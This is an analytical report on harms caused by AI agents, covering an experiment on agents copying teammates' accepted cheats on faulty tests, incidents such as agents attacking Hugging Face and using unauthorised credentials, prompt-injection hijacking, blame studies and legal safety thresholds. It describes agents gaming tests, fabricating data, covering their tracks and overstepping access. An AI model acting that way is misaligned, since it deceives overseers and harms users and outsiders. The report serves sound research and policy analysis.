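Many deployers now run agents in teams that share files, notes and finished work, so agents can copy each other's shortcuts. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents working on mathematical proofs. One found that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem so that an unproved conjecture became trivially true, and it saved the trick in its memory as a breakthrough. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent proofs. The group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems. Vaid notes that some agents in this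 study reported the cheating but could not stop it.

More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main period of the Hugging Face attack quickly joined in, which looks like another case of copying. But Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those who joined may have been unusually ready to do so. To separate the influence of other agents from prior inclination, a researcher has to control which agents see the bad example.

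Vaid did this in November 2026, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked through. Vaid fixed the design and analysis of each experiment before running it. Every agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. Vaid instructed agents not to tamper with the tests or write code to fit them, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could submit honest code that failed, report the fault, or cheat. In the team experiments, it could also open a record of its teammates' earlier submissions.

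| What the agent had in front of it | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 7% |
| A team record with only honest work | 4% |
| A team record with a cheat marked "accepted" | 94% |
| In a network of 256 agents, no cheating neighbour | 2% |
| In a network of 256 agents, at least one cheating neighbour | 44% |

In the networks, each agent saw the previous work of six neighbours, without labels showing whether the system had accepted it. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest. Where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the others that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. The comparison between 44% and 2% is less reliable than the experiments with a planted record, because cheating may cluster in networks whose problem is easy to cheat on. Seeing honest neighbours fail also led some agents to cheat. But almost no agents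 cheated in large teams with an empty record, which suggests that the neighbours' example caused much of the cheating.

All the figures in the table come from one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Vaid found that a single accepted cheat in the record also made other OpenAI models cheat more often. GPT-4.1's cheating rose from 9% of cases to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This doesn't show that one developer's models are safe in general, because Vaid also cites a study by Hu and colleagues (2026) in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

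An accepted cheat may act as permission for other agents to cheat, and it also gives them a method that works. When Vaid changed only the label, marking the cheat as reversed by an audit and the cheater as penalised, copying fell from 96% to 68%, so permission mattered, but most agents still used the method. Even after an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated. A deployer that finds a bad shortcut in its agents' shared files might therefore do better to delete it than to mark it as wrong, although Vaid did not test deletion.

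The habit of cheating lasted as long as the conversation continued. Given a new problem and an empty record, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% if they had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% versus 32%. Restarting agents between tasks may therefore remove much of the effect, but the agents would lose what they have learned about the user's affairs.

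Vaid tested agents only on programming exercises that they could not pass honestly, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. No outsider stood to lose anything, so the results can't establish that a sales agent would copy another agent's lie to a customer. They do show that a developer could find little cheating when testing a model by itself, and then see a lot of it once a deployer ran the same model in a team of agents.

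Warnings from honest agents reduced the spread of cheating, but they were less effective once the record showed the cheat as accepted. When an agent posted in the team chat that the test was faulty and that the rules forbade the trick, 20% of the agents that saw an unlabelled cheat also cheated. When the record already showed the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite the same warning.

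## Is such harm an accident, misuse or neither?

Nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents to attack Hugging Face, and nobody at PocketOS wanted an agent to delete the company's data. AI safety researchers usually call such harms accidents rather than misuse. The distinction is easy to apply when one person builds a system, gives it a task and watches it work. It is harder when an agent has a developer, a deployer, a user and perhaps an attacker, because they may all have wanted different things.

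### How researchers came to divide the risks

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives an influential account of accidents: a designer has an objective in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system built for it produces harmful and unexpected results. In one example, a robot is rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because its objective gives the vase no value. The designer could add a penalty for breaking vases but could never list everything else the robot might damage.

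The gym booking fits this account well, since the stranger's place on the waiting list corresponds to the vase. Amodei and colleagues say that the real aim is to avoid "negative externalities", the economist's term for harm to outsiders. But their definition depends on what the designer intended, which suits a system whose designer also chooses its task. With an agent, a customer chooses the task long after the developer has trained the model. They also treated security as a separate subject, so their account doesn't settle what to call an attack on a system that otherwise works.

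Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) wrote in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse had become the prevailing approach. They objected that both categories focus attention on the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. Their main example is a fatal Uber self-driving car crash in 2018. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system, but it had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

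Zwetsloot and Dafoe called for a "structural" perspective, which covers risks that arise from incentives and competition. They suggest asking whether the risk would have stayed much the same if one person had behaved differently. If so, the causes are probably structural, and the remedy has to change the incentives. Within a country, they write, regulation and legal liability often do this. The approval screen on a payment agent is comparable to Uber's brake. A deployer that fears annoying its customers has a reason to remove the screen, and customers can leave a deployer that keeps it for one that doesn't.

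### Krueger's attack on the distinction

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the AI researcher David Krueger asks people to stop drawing the distinction without caveats. He is writing about existential risk, the danger that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. He expects companies to deploy AI recklessly unless regulation stops them, because they gain from it while others bear much of the risk. He argues that calling the result an accident makes it sound unpredictable and absolves people who should have known better. In the comments below the post, he wrote that "a known side-effect is not an accident." He also argues that calling the result misuse suggests that somebody set out to do harm, when almost nobody wants to destroy the world.

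Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" was the more forgiving word, since it suggests that no particular person or company was at fault. Krueger agreed that this was a good point but still worried that people who hear "accident" will conclude that developers only need to be more careful, and will overlook the incentives that discourage care.

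Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, wants to call any bad outcome an accident if the designers didn't want it, however negligent they were. He pointed out that the presidential commission on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident had "accident" in its name and still assigned plenty of blame. Rob Bensinger also classified harm by whether the developers intended it. He would even call it an accident if a would-be dictator lost control of his AI, because the dictator's wishes make no difference once he can't carry them out.

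Part of this dispute is only about what the word "accident" suggests, and Krueger has some support here. Another commenter noted that road-safety specialists are giving up the word because it implies that nobody is to blame. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines accidents as failures that happen despite developers' good intentions and "reasonable safety practices". That definition excludes disasters caused by a developer's carelessness, which Byrnes's definition counts as accidents.

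There is also a substantive disagreement. Krueger asked Bensinger whether "intend" meant seeking an outcome or merely knowing that it was likely to follow. The distinction between accident and misuse is fairly clear in the first sense but unclear in the second, because a company can foresee a harm, dislike it and go ahead anyway. Byrnes agreed with Krueger that some harms are neither accident nor misuse. He imagined a war in which both sides' AI systems do what their generals want and everyone dies in the crossfire.

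The same question arises with existing agents. A developer that publishes how often prompt injection succeeds against its agent knows that criminals will hijack some of its customers' agents. Under Krueger's rule, the resulting thefts are known side effects and therefore not accidents. This seems too broad, because carmakers know that some of their cars will crash, yet most people would still call a particular crash an accident. Knowing the rate still matters because the developer can no longer say it had no reason to take precautions.

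### Two current schemes

Shah later led the work on Google DeepMind's own scheme, with Dafoe among his co-authors. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) uses four headings.

- Misuse: the user deliberately has the system cause harm, against the developer's wishes.
- Misalignment: the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend.
- Mistakes: the system causes harm without knowing that it will.
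- Structural risks: harm comes from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it.

"Knowingly" is a technical term here and does not require a conscious mind. A harm counts as misalignment if its cause lies in the model or its training, so that the system could in principle have predicted it, even if the model cannot state the reason. The harm is a mistake if its cause lies in surroundings the system had no information about. For example, a joke about death is a mistake if the user is at a funeral and nobody told the system. Shah and colleagues stress that the four areas overlap and leave gaps, because they grouped risks by the remedies that work against them.

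The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include both ordinary unreliability and loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control. Systemic risks are the effects of widespread use, such as lost jobs and weakened human judgement. This last category is narrower than what Zwetsloot and Dafoe meant by structure. A deployer that drops a safeguard to keep up with its competitors would not fit there, and the report discusses such pressure separately, as an obstacle to managing risk.

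The report covers prompt injection under two of its three headings, malfunctions and malicious use. It describes prompt injection in a box in the malfunctions section, while noting that the section otherwise deals with unintended failures. It then refers readers to the section on cyberattacks, which falls under malicious use.

### Whose intention counts in the four cases

Considering one party at a time removes much of the confusion about whether such harm is an accident, misuse or neither. The last column applies DeepMind's test to the agent itself.

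| Case | Developer | User | Outside attacker | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked agent | Did not want the theft | Did not want the theft | Wanted it | Mistake or misalignment, depending on what the model had registered |
| Overreaching agent | Did not want the break-in | Wanted only a place in the class | None | Probably misalignment |
| Careless instruction | Did not want the fraud | Wanted money and may have suspected fraud | None | Probably misalignment |
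| Criminal order | Did not want the fraud | Wanted it | None | Followed the order after its safeguards failed |

When a criminal hijacks an agent with a poisoned invoice, the harm is misuse by the criminal but an accident for the user. The definition of misuse from Shah and colleagues at DeepMind mentions only users, which leaves out the criminal. However, they liken it to an older definition of malicious use that includes compromising an AI system to harm someone else, as the criminal does here. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) instead classifies harm by the intentions of the operator, the person or firm that deploys the agent, so it lists prompt injection under unintentional harm. The two classifications don't conflict, because the operator did not intend the harm that the criminal caused.

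The payment looks like a mistake in DeepMind's sense if the model treated the planted sentence as its user's instruction and nothing in the model marked it as suspect. It would count as misalignment if researchers could find signs inside the model that it had detected the text as an attack, though the user loses the same amount of money in both cases.

In the simplest case of an overreaching agent, neither the user nor the developer wanted the harm, and no attacker was involved. "Misalignment" describes this better than "mistake" because the likely cause, training that rewards finished tasks, lies inside the system. In a commercial example from Chocron and colleagues, a company tells an agent to reduce cancellations, and the agent finds that guilt-laden messages work and goes on to harass customers. The gym case would be closer to misuse if Florian Roth was right that asking to move up the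 list amounted to asking for the trick.

Whether harm from a careless instruction is accident or misuse depends on what the user suspected. The pyramid scheme was an accident if it never occurred to him that the agent might commit fraud, and misuse if he was counting on fraud, however innocent his words. Neither word describes well a user who thinks fraud quite likely and would rather not hear about it. Like the companies in Krueger's argument, he accepts a risk to other people for his own benefit. All three users could type "make me lots of money", so a record of the instruction would not show what the user suspected.

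The criminal order is misuse in every scheme. It is also a failure from the developer's point of view, because the developer trained the model to refuse. A definition based on the designer's intentions, like that of Amodei and colleagues, could arguably count a successful jailbreak as an accident too.

### Do people use vague goals to cheat?

Some real users would rather not know what an agent does for them. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested whether people cheat more when they can leave the details to a machine in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025). Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by reporting higher numbers.

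In the first study, researchers randomly assigned 597 participants in the United States to four groups. People in the first group reported the rolls themselves, and about 95% were honest. Those in the second group wrote a rule for which number a machine should report for each roll, and about 75% were honest. People in the third group chose one of three sets of example reports for the machine to learn from, and about 50% picked the honest set. Those in the fourth group set a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", and only about 15% chose full accuracy. In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the rates among those who did were very similar.

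Köbis and colleagues' explanation is that people find it morally harder to give an explicit order to lie. Someone who writes "if the roll is 1, report 6" has to recognise that this is cheating, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit doesn't have to spell out the lie. This is plausible, but the 85% who counted as cheats did not all want the biggest possible lie, because they included anyone who moved the dial even one notch from full accuracy. Participants also stood to gain at most 60 cents, and no one in particular lost the money.

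Another experiment is closer to how people use agents. Its 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, and by their own account about 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating. Independent raters put the share at 40%. Both figures are far below the rate for the dial, so typing instructions does not by itself lead most people to cheat. Participants also did not ask for more cheating when writing to a machine than when writing to a person. In a later test, where under-reporting income reduced a donation to the Red Cross, they asked for slightly more cheating from machines, telling them to declare 83% of the income on average, compared with 85% for people.

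The larger difference was that AI models obeyed more often than people did. Human helpers carried out roughly 25 to 40% of the requests for complete dishonesty, even though refusing cost them money. The AI models carried out about 60% in the tax test and 95% in the die test. These models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. General reminders about honesty had limited effect on most of the tested models. An explicit ban on the particular lie, placed directly after the user's instruction, worked best, but a deployer could hardly write one in advance for every task.

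Delegation sometimes makes people behave better. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports this effect in a game where a group must contribute enough money to avoid a shared loss. But contributors in that game also protect themselves, whereas a user who gives an agent a vague money-making goal may gain from harm to strangers.

In the case of the careless instruction, the experiments make it risky to assume that a user who named only a goal was innocent, but they give no grounds for assuming he was guilty. They do suggest that deployers can influence how often the problem arises. Köbis and colleagues advise against interfaces that make it easy to claim ignorance of what the machine will do. If an agent had to show its user the plan before hiring anyone, it would be much harder for him to claim he didn't know.

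### Whom people blame

A user's state of mind may matter in law, but ordinary people's judgements also matter, particularly where a jury decides. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online studies with participants in the UK and the US. In the scenario, which closely resembles the careless instruction, a user named Henry Brown asks an AI to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides by itself to hack hundreds of bank accounts.

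In the second study, about 160 people each read one of three versions and rated Brown and the AI separately on scales from 0 to 100.

| What happened in the story | Brown as cause | AI as cause | Blame for Brown | Blame for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown told the AI to hack the bank | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| Brown asked for money and the AI chose to hack | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| Brown only described his political plans, and the AI chose both the goal and the hack | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

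People therefore distinguish clearly between a criminal order and a careless instruction, but barely between a user who set a vague goal and one who set none. Participants still put Brown's blame near 50 when he had asked for nothing unlawful, so they did not treat him as a bystander.

The AI also received less blame than a person who made the same choice. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI asked a person to make money and the person chose to hack the bank, the person's blame averaged about 94, compared with 74 for the AI.

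Participants judged the user, Brown, less harshly when the story included a developer. In one version the developer had skipped security tests that could have revealed the danger. Participants rated the developer and the AI about equally as causes, and their ratings of Brown fell, although this version also said that he had left the AI unsupervised. In another version Brown ordered the hack, and the developer had released the AI after tests showed that it could attack banks. Participants rated Brown and the developer as similar causes but blamed Brown more. They gave the developer similar ratings for cause and blame whether it had ignored the tests or never run them.

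Brown's ratings also fell when Carro and Lagnado split the AI into a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. With the vague goal, his blame dropped from 50 to 28, though he had done nothing different. The tool received more blame (79) than the model (70). Most real agents are divided this way, often into a developer's model and a deployer's software, so a defendant might seem more or less to blame depending on how much of the technical chain a lawyer describes.

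Carro and Lagnado's participants were reacting to a short story in which the facts were certain. In a real dispute, people would argue about what the user wanted, and a court would instruct the jury on the law. Participants also blamed the AI, which nobody can sue. The results are best read as a warning that jurors may be inclined to blame a party that can't pay.

### What the labels are good for

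The labels "accident" and "misuse" are most useful for choosing remedies. A developer can fight misuse by training models to refuse, watching for suspicious accounts and restricting access to dangerous abilities. These measures don't help much against mistakes, for which Shah and colleagues recommend testing, gradual deployment and automatic checks on each action before it takes effect. Chocron and colleagues also use intent to choose a method, in their case for tracing a harmful agent to the account behind it. They place a distinctive text where the agent will read it and ask the company hosting the model to search its logs for that text. If the operator is innocent, a made-up reference code is enough. A malicious operator might filter such codes out, so the text then has to be information that the agent needs for its task.

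The hijacked agent shows the limits of this approach, because it needs remedies of both kinds. Screening users for bad intentions would not catch the criminal, who never opens an account with the developer. A spending cap limits the loss whether the cause is an attack, a mistake or the user's own dishonesty. A remedy for one problem can also worsen another. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that many current techniques for making AI follow people's goals plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. The paper concerns future systems far more capable than today's, but the mechanism is simple enough to apply now, since an agent that carries out its user's wishes more faithfully is safer for the stranger on the waiting list but also more useful to a fraudster.

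The labels are of more doubtful use for **predicting harm**. Knowing whether an adversary is involved helps, because a criminal, unlike a broken booking page, adapts to defences. But "accident" covers too many processes to support a forecast. In 2025 Riedl and Desai thought it increasingly unlikely that an agent with an innocent goal would carry out a plan that overtly harmed others, although they allowed that it might exceed its authority without understanding the consequences. The gym booking and the PocketOS deletion followed within about a year. Two incidents don't establish a trend, and the forecast may still hold for most tasks, but it would have been a poor reason to leave an agent unsupervised. The labels also leave out causes that change how often every kind of harm occurs, such as competition to remove approval screens.

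The labels "accident" and "misuse" mislead most when they are used to assign blame. Calling a harm an accident means that certain people did not want it, but they may still be liable, because negligence law exists largely for harms that nobody wanted. Chocron and colleagues say explicitly that their category of unintentional harm leaves open whether the operator is responsible. The word "misuse" can mislead by drawing all the attention to the criminal. The sender of the poisoned invoice is plainly the most to blame, but a deployer that let its agent pay any account named in an email may share the blame. Whether the criminal's act frees the developer from paying damages is a separate legal question, and so is whether the harm is severe enough to belong in a safety plan.

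Blame depends on finer distinctions than "accident" and "misuse" can express. A person may want a harm, know that it will happen, suspect that it will, or fail to notice what a careful person would have noticed. Krueger illustrated his post with a slide of legal terms for such degrees of fault, and these terms fit the careless instruction better than either label does. A judgment of that user would depend on whether he had seen the agent's plan, whether he had reason to doubt that honest work could earn so much money so quickly, and what he did when the first payments arrived.

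## Should these harms count in the safety threat model?

A threat model lists the harms, causes and actors that a safety effort aims to guard against. The largest AI developers publish theirs, and California law and an EU code of practice now influence what they contain. These documents focus on catastrophes. Some mention acts that an agent might commit if it goes wrong, such as theft, but their thresholds for harm are far above anything the gym booking or a single poisoned invoice could cause.

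### California's billion-dollar threshold

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), this means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The harm has to arise from "a single incident" in which the model does at least one of these things:

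- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- evades the control of its developer or user
- acts without meaningful human supervision in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

Theft here includes "theft by false pretense", which means lying to people so that they hand over their property. The statute counts intangible property, which probably covers money in a bank account, although PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* notes that a fall in the value of shares doesn't count. An agent that defrauds strangers unprompted can therefore fall within the definition. But some of the wording is hard to apply to software. A human commits this crime only if they intend to defraud, and the statute doesn't explain what intent to assume when an agent tells the lie. It is also unclear whether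 a user who clicks "approve" without reading provides meaningful supervision.

The phrase "single incident" is also hard to apply, because SB 53 doesn't define "incident". Suppose 40 travel companies run sales agents on the same model, and after a faulty update the agents start taking $2,000 deposits for holiday homes that aren't available. If 600,000 customers pay, they lose $1.2 billion in total, which is $200 million over the $1 billion threshold. All of those losses count together if the update is the incident. If each company's sales are a separate incident, the average loss is $30 million, and if each sale is, the loss is $2,000.

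Treating the update as the incident fits the law's purpose best, since a single mistake caused all the losses and correcting it would have stopped them. But in ordinary speech an incident happens at a particular time and place, and 600,000 sales over several months don't sound like one. The problem is familiar in insurance law. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the World Trade Center's leaseholder and its insurers went to court over whether the two plane crashes there were one "occurrence" or two, and juries gave different answers for different insurers.

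The answer may also depend on how the fault arose. If the model had told this lie in a small share of sales since its release, there would be no update to identify as the cause, and steady losses of the same size might never count as an incident. It would be odd to treat a defect more leniently because it was there from the start. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review each year the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers, but the review doesn't include the damage threshold.

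### How the other thresholds compare

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) are the companies' own policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) summarises the EU code, which developers choose whether to sign.

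| Document | How severe the harm must be | Main risks covered |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, own policy | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself |
| OpenAI, legal compliance | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident | Cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation, loss of control |
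| Anthropic | The most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems, with no figure | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research |
| Google DeepMind | "Severe" harm and, since April 2026, some "significant" harm, with thresholds based on what a model can do | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, misalignment and automated AI research |
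| EU code, as described by ALLAI | Systemic risk to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control |

The holiday-home fraud falls far below OpenAI's threshold. If "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, the agents would have to take $2,000 from each of 100 million people to reach it. OpenAI says it set the threshold high so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size. This policy dates from April 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing a new version, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company was still applying the existing one in September.

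Under one part of that policy, the harm from small crimes can be added together. OpenAI studies, but does not yet track closely, a model's ability to survive by itself, resist shutdown, gather resources and commit illegal acts that "collectively" cause severe harm. This wording does not require the harm to come from a single incident. However, it describes a model that has escaped and is supporting itself, which does not fit an ordinary sales agent.

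OpenAI's compliance document comes closer to covering the four cases, because its definition of loss of control includes autonomous conduct that would be theft if a human did it. But the document sorts models into tiers by how well they work alone, deceive people and evade monitoring, so an agent that lies clumsily to thousands of customers could stay in the lowest tier. OpenAI describes most of these tiers as exploratory.

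Anthropic already handles catastrophic risks and other harms separately. Its main policy leaves the figures in SB 53 to other documents, and it assigns non-catastrophic concerns to its usage policy and its research on social effects. Anthropic says its California compliance framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage and loss of control.

Small harms can count as evidence more easily under Google DeepMind's policy. When the company decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it considers how often related events have happened and how severe they were. A record of petty frauds could in principle affect that decision, though the company decides which events count as related. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the policy for relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

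The EU code leaves the most room for the argument that small losses add up. Signatories must always assess the four risks in the table's last row and also look for other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk partly by a model's reach and by whether harm can spread at scale, so a systemic risk doesn't have to involve one dramatic event. But the code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, not to AI systems built on them. A travel company that deploys a sales agent has no duties under it, even if a simple check that each home was available could have stopped the fraud.

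### How the Hugging Face intrusion fell through

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell the state about its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The law gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services, but three of the four kinds of incident require death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm. A cyberattack is the sort of conduct the law lists, and the agents carried out more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, but nobody was hurt and no reported loss came near $1 billion.

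KQED also attributes the gap to an exclusion for safety evaluations, but the exclusion in the text published by AGORA is narrower. It covers only the remaining kind of incident, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and only if the evaluation was designed to bring out that deception. OpenAI designed its test to bring out hacking, so the exclusion may not have applied. Even then, OpenAI would have had to report the deception only if it showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mostly trying to fool an automatic scorer, which weakens the case for a duty to report but doesn't settle it.

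The public might not have learned of the attack even if OpenAI had reported it to the state, because California exempts these reports from its public records law and the state's yearly summary will be anonymized. According to KQED, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had disclosed containment failures by late July. Other developers may have had none or may not have disclosed them. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considers the law strong but that the work isn't finished.

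OpenAI has since started to disclose smaller failures voluntarily. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a model that searched public code for exposed access keys, tried to use disposable email accounts and then made up earnings data when it couldn't find the real figures. Under its new procedure, OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and to favour disclosure when it isn't sure an incident matters. The procedure treats minor failures as useful evidence, regardless of how much harm they caused. But the company still chooses what to publish, and Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the industry has no common disclosure standard.

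### The case for counting small harms

Small and large harms can have the same cause. The agent at PocketOS used a token it had come across, OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face with stolen credentials, and the model that invented earnings data had first searched for other people's keys. In all three incidents, a model used or tried to find access that nobody had given it, and the damage depended largely on what that access let the model do. An agent that did the same inside an electricity company could cause much more harm. A safety team that ignored minor incidents would therefore lose information about how serious ones could happen.

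In his essay on AI crimes, a shorter version of his argument about the careless instruction, Krook says he thinks researchers have wrongly assumed that AI can commit only cybercrimes or help to invent weapons. An agent can also hire people online for physical tasks without telling any of them the whole plan. In his example, someone rents a van at an agent's request, and the van is later used in a terrorist attack. An agent could run a small fraud in the same way, and Krook expects hundreds of crimes for which nobody is responsible.

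One sceptical reader pointed out that criminals can already hire unwitting helpers but rarely get far, because some of the helpers realise what is going on, and asked Krook for plans that would work. The request is fair because the van is a hypothetical and the essay doesn't show that an agent could complete such a plot. Another reader suggested that the usual starting point would be a person's vague instruction rather than an agent that sets out by itself to gather money and power. Krook agreed, which makes the problem look more like one of consumer products than of rogue AI.

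Another objection was that an innocent user is unlikely to get a law-abiding developer's model to commit crimes unless future models are drastically misaligned. Someone replied that AI systems often break things, and was told that older coding agents did so because they misunderstood their surroundings, not because they planned to get around security. The Hugging Face attack weakens the objection, because the agents took part knowing that the attack was unethical. But it doesn't refute the objection, because OpenAI had deliberately switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking.

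Frequent harms are also easier to measure. Suppose an agent makes a small harmful error in one task in 1,000 and a disastrous one in one task in 100 million. In a million independent tasks, a developer would expect about 1,000 small errors, enough to estimate their rate to within about 6%. The expected number of disasters would be 0.01, with a 99% chance of seeing none. Small harms may therefore be almost the only real-world data a developer has before a disaster.

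Small losses can also add up to more than the expected loss from a rare disaster. A 1% yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster costs $1 billion a year on average, slightly less than a certain $1.2 billion a year in small frauds. But it matters whether the harm can be reversed, which these averages leave out. A bank can refund a deposit, and a developer can correct a model after the first few thousand complaints, whereas some disasters can't be undone.

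For a risk to qualify for OpenAI's closest tracking, people must feel the harm at once or have no feasible way to remedy it. The risk must also be "net new", meaning that the outcome was not possible before frontier AI at that scale, at that cost or by that kind of actor. Fraud itself is old, but fraud that costs almost nothing to repeat 600,000 times might count as net new. It fits the remedy criterion less well, because losses that build up over months leave time to act, though only if somebody is counting them.

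### The case for a separate track

Safety teams have limited time, and companies also use their safety frameworks to decide whether they may go ahead with a model. Under its own policy, OpenAI must halt further development of a model that reaches a "critical" level until it has specified good enough safeguards. If ordinary fraud could trigger such a rule, a developer would have to stop nearly every model or get used to making exceptions, which would be dangerous when a real catastrophe threatened. This is a good reason not to lower the severity thresholds, but a developer can still count small harms without letting each one stop a release.

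Other institutions already deal with fraud and weak security. Banks investigate suspicious payments, consumer agencies pursue deceptive sellers, and security teams close the gaps that intruders use. Fried and Sabin report that many security experts think basic controls could have prevented many of the recent AI incidents. OpenAI partly agrees, and its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments to require developers, deployers, users and the services that host models to secure the systems they control. The case for basic controls is convincing for the hijacked agent, since a list of approved payees would protect the user whatever the model's motives.

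The existing institutions are less able to notice a pattern. In the holiday-home example, each bank would know only about its own customers, and each travel company only about its own sales. The developer could best connect losses at 40 companies to one update, but only if complaints reached it with the date and model version. Without that information, if these harms were handled on a separate track, everyone could end up treating a fault that caused a billion dollars in losses as a series of small disputes.

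Stopping common fraud may also reveal little about deliberate deception by very capable models. A model that was trying to escape human control might handle every invoice honestly, because a petty theft would give it away. A low rate of small harms would then not show that the model was safe. The approved-payee list would stop the theft without revealing why the model attempted it.

This argument works well for misread invoices but not for all small incidents. Fried and Sabin describe some models that left instructions for their future selves to cover their tracks after cheating. OpenAI found 27 summaries in which an unreleased model, describing its own work, had written directions to ignore developer messages. Incidents like these may cost nobody any money, so a dollar threshold would exclude them along with the case of the overpriced eggs.

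Sorting incidents by the model's behaviour would make more sense than sorting them by the size of the loss. A safety team should examine cases where an agent hid what it had done, used access nobody gave it or carried on after a clear refusal, even if the damage was trivial. Fraud and security teams can handle most of the rest, provided they tell the safety team about anything that recurs across users of the same model. The safety team would then examine the gym booking but not most poisoned invoices.

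### Would small harms predict large ones?

In industry, preventing minor accidents doesn't always prevent major ones. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, estimated that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents without injury. Many companies concluded that preventing the minor accidents would prevent the major ones too. In 2005 a chemical unit at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled, and the resulting explosion killed 15 workers. Precautions against minor accidents, such as slips on stairs, don't prevent that kind of failure. An independent panel led by James Baker later found that BP had wrongly taken its improving rate of personal injuries as a sign that its refineries were safe from such disasters.

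AI agents might be different, because the same model produces both small and large errors. But even for the same model, a rate measured in one setting may not hold in another. Vaid's agents, for instance, cheated far more often after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted.

Researchers could compare models to see whether small harms are linked to severe ones. They would measure each model's rate of small harms per 1,000 real tasks and how often it caused severe damage in simulations, then check whether the two rates rise together. The models would need to be of similar ability, since a weak model may mishandle invoices yet be unable to cause a disaster. Having few models to compare is also a problem, because with 12, a correlation must exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and models from the same developer are hardly independent.

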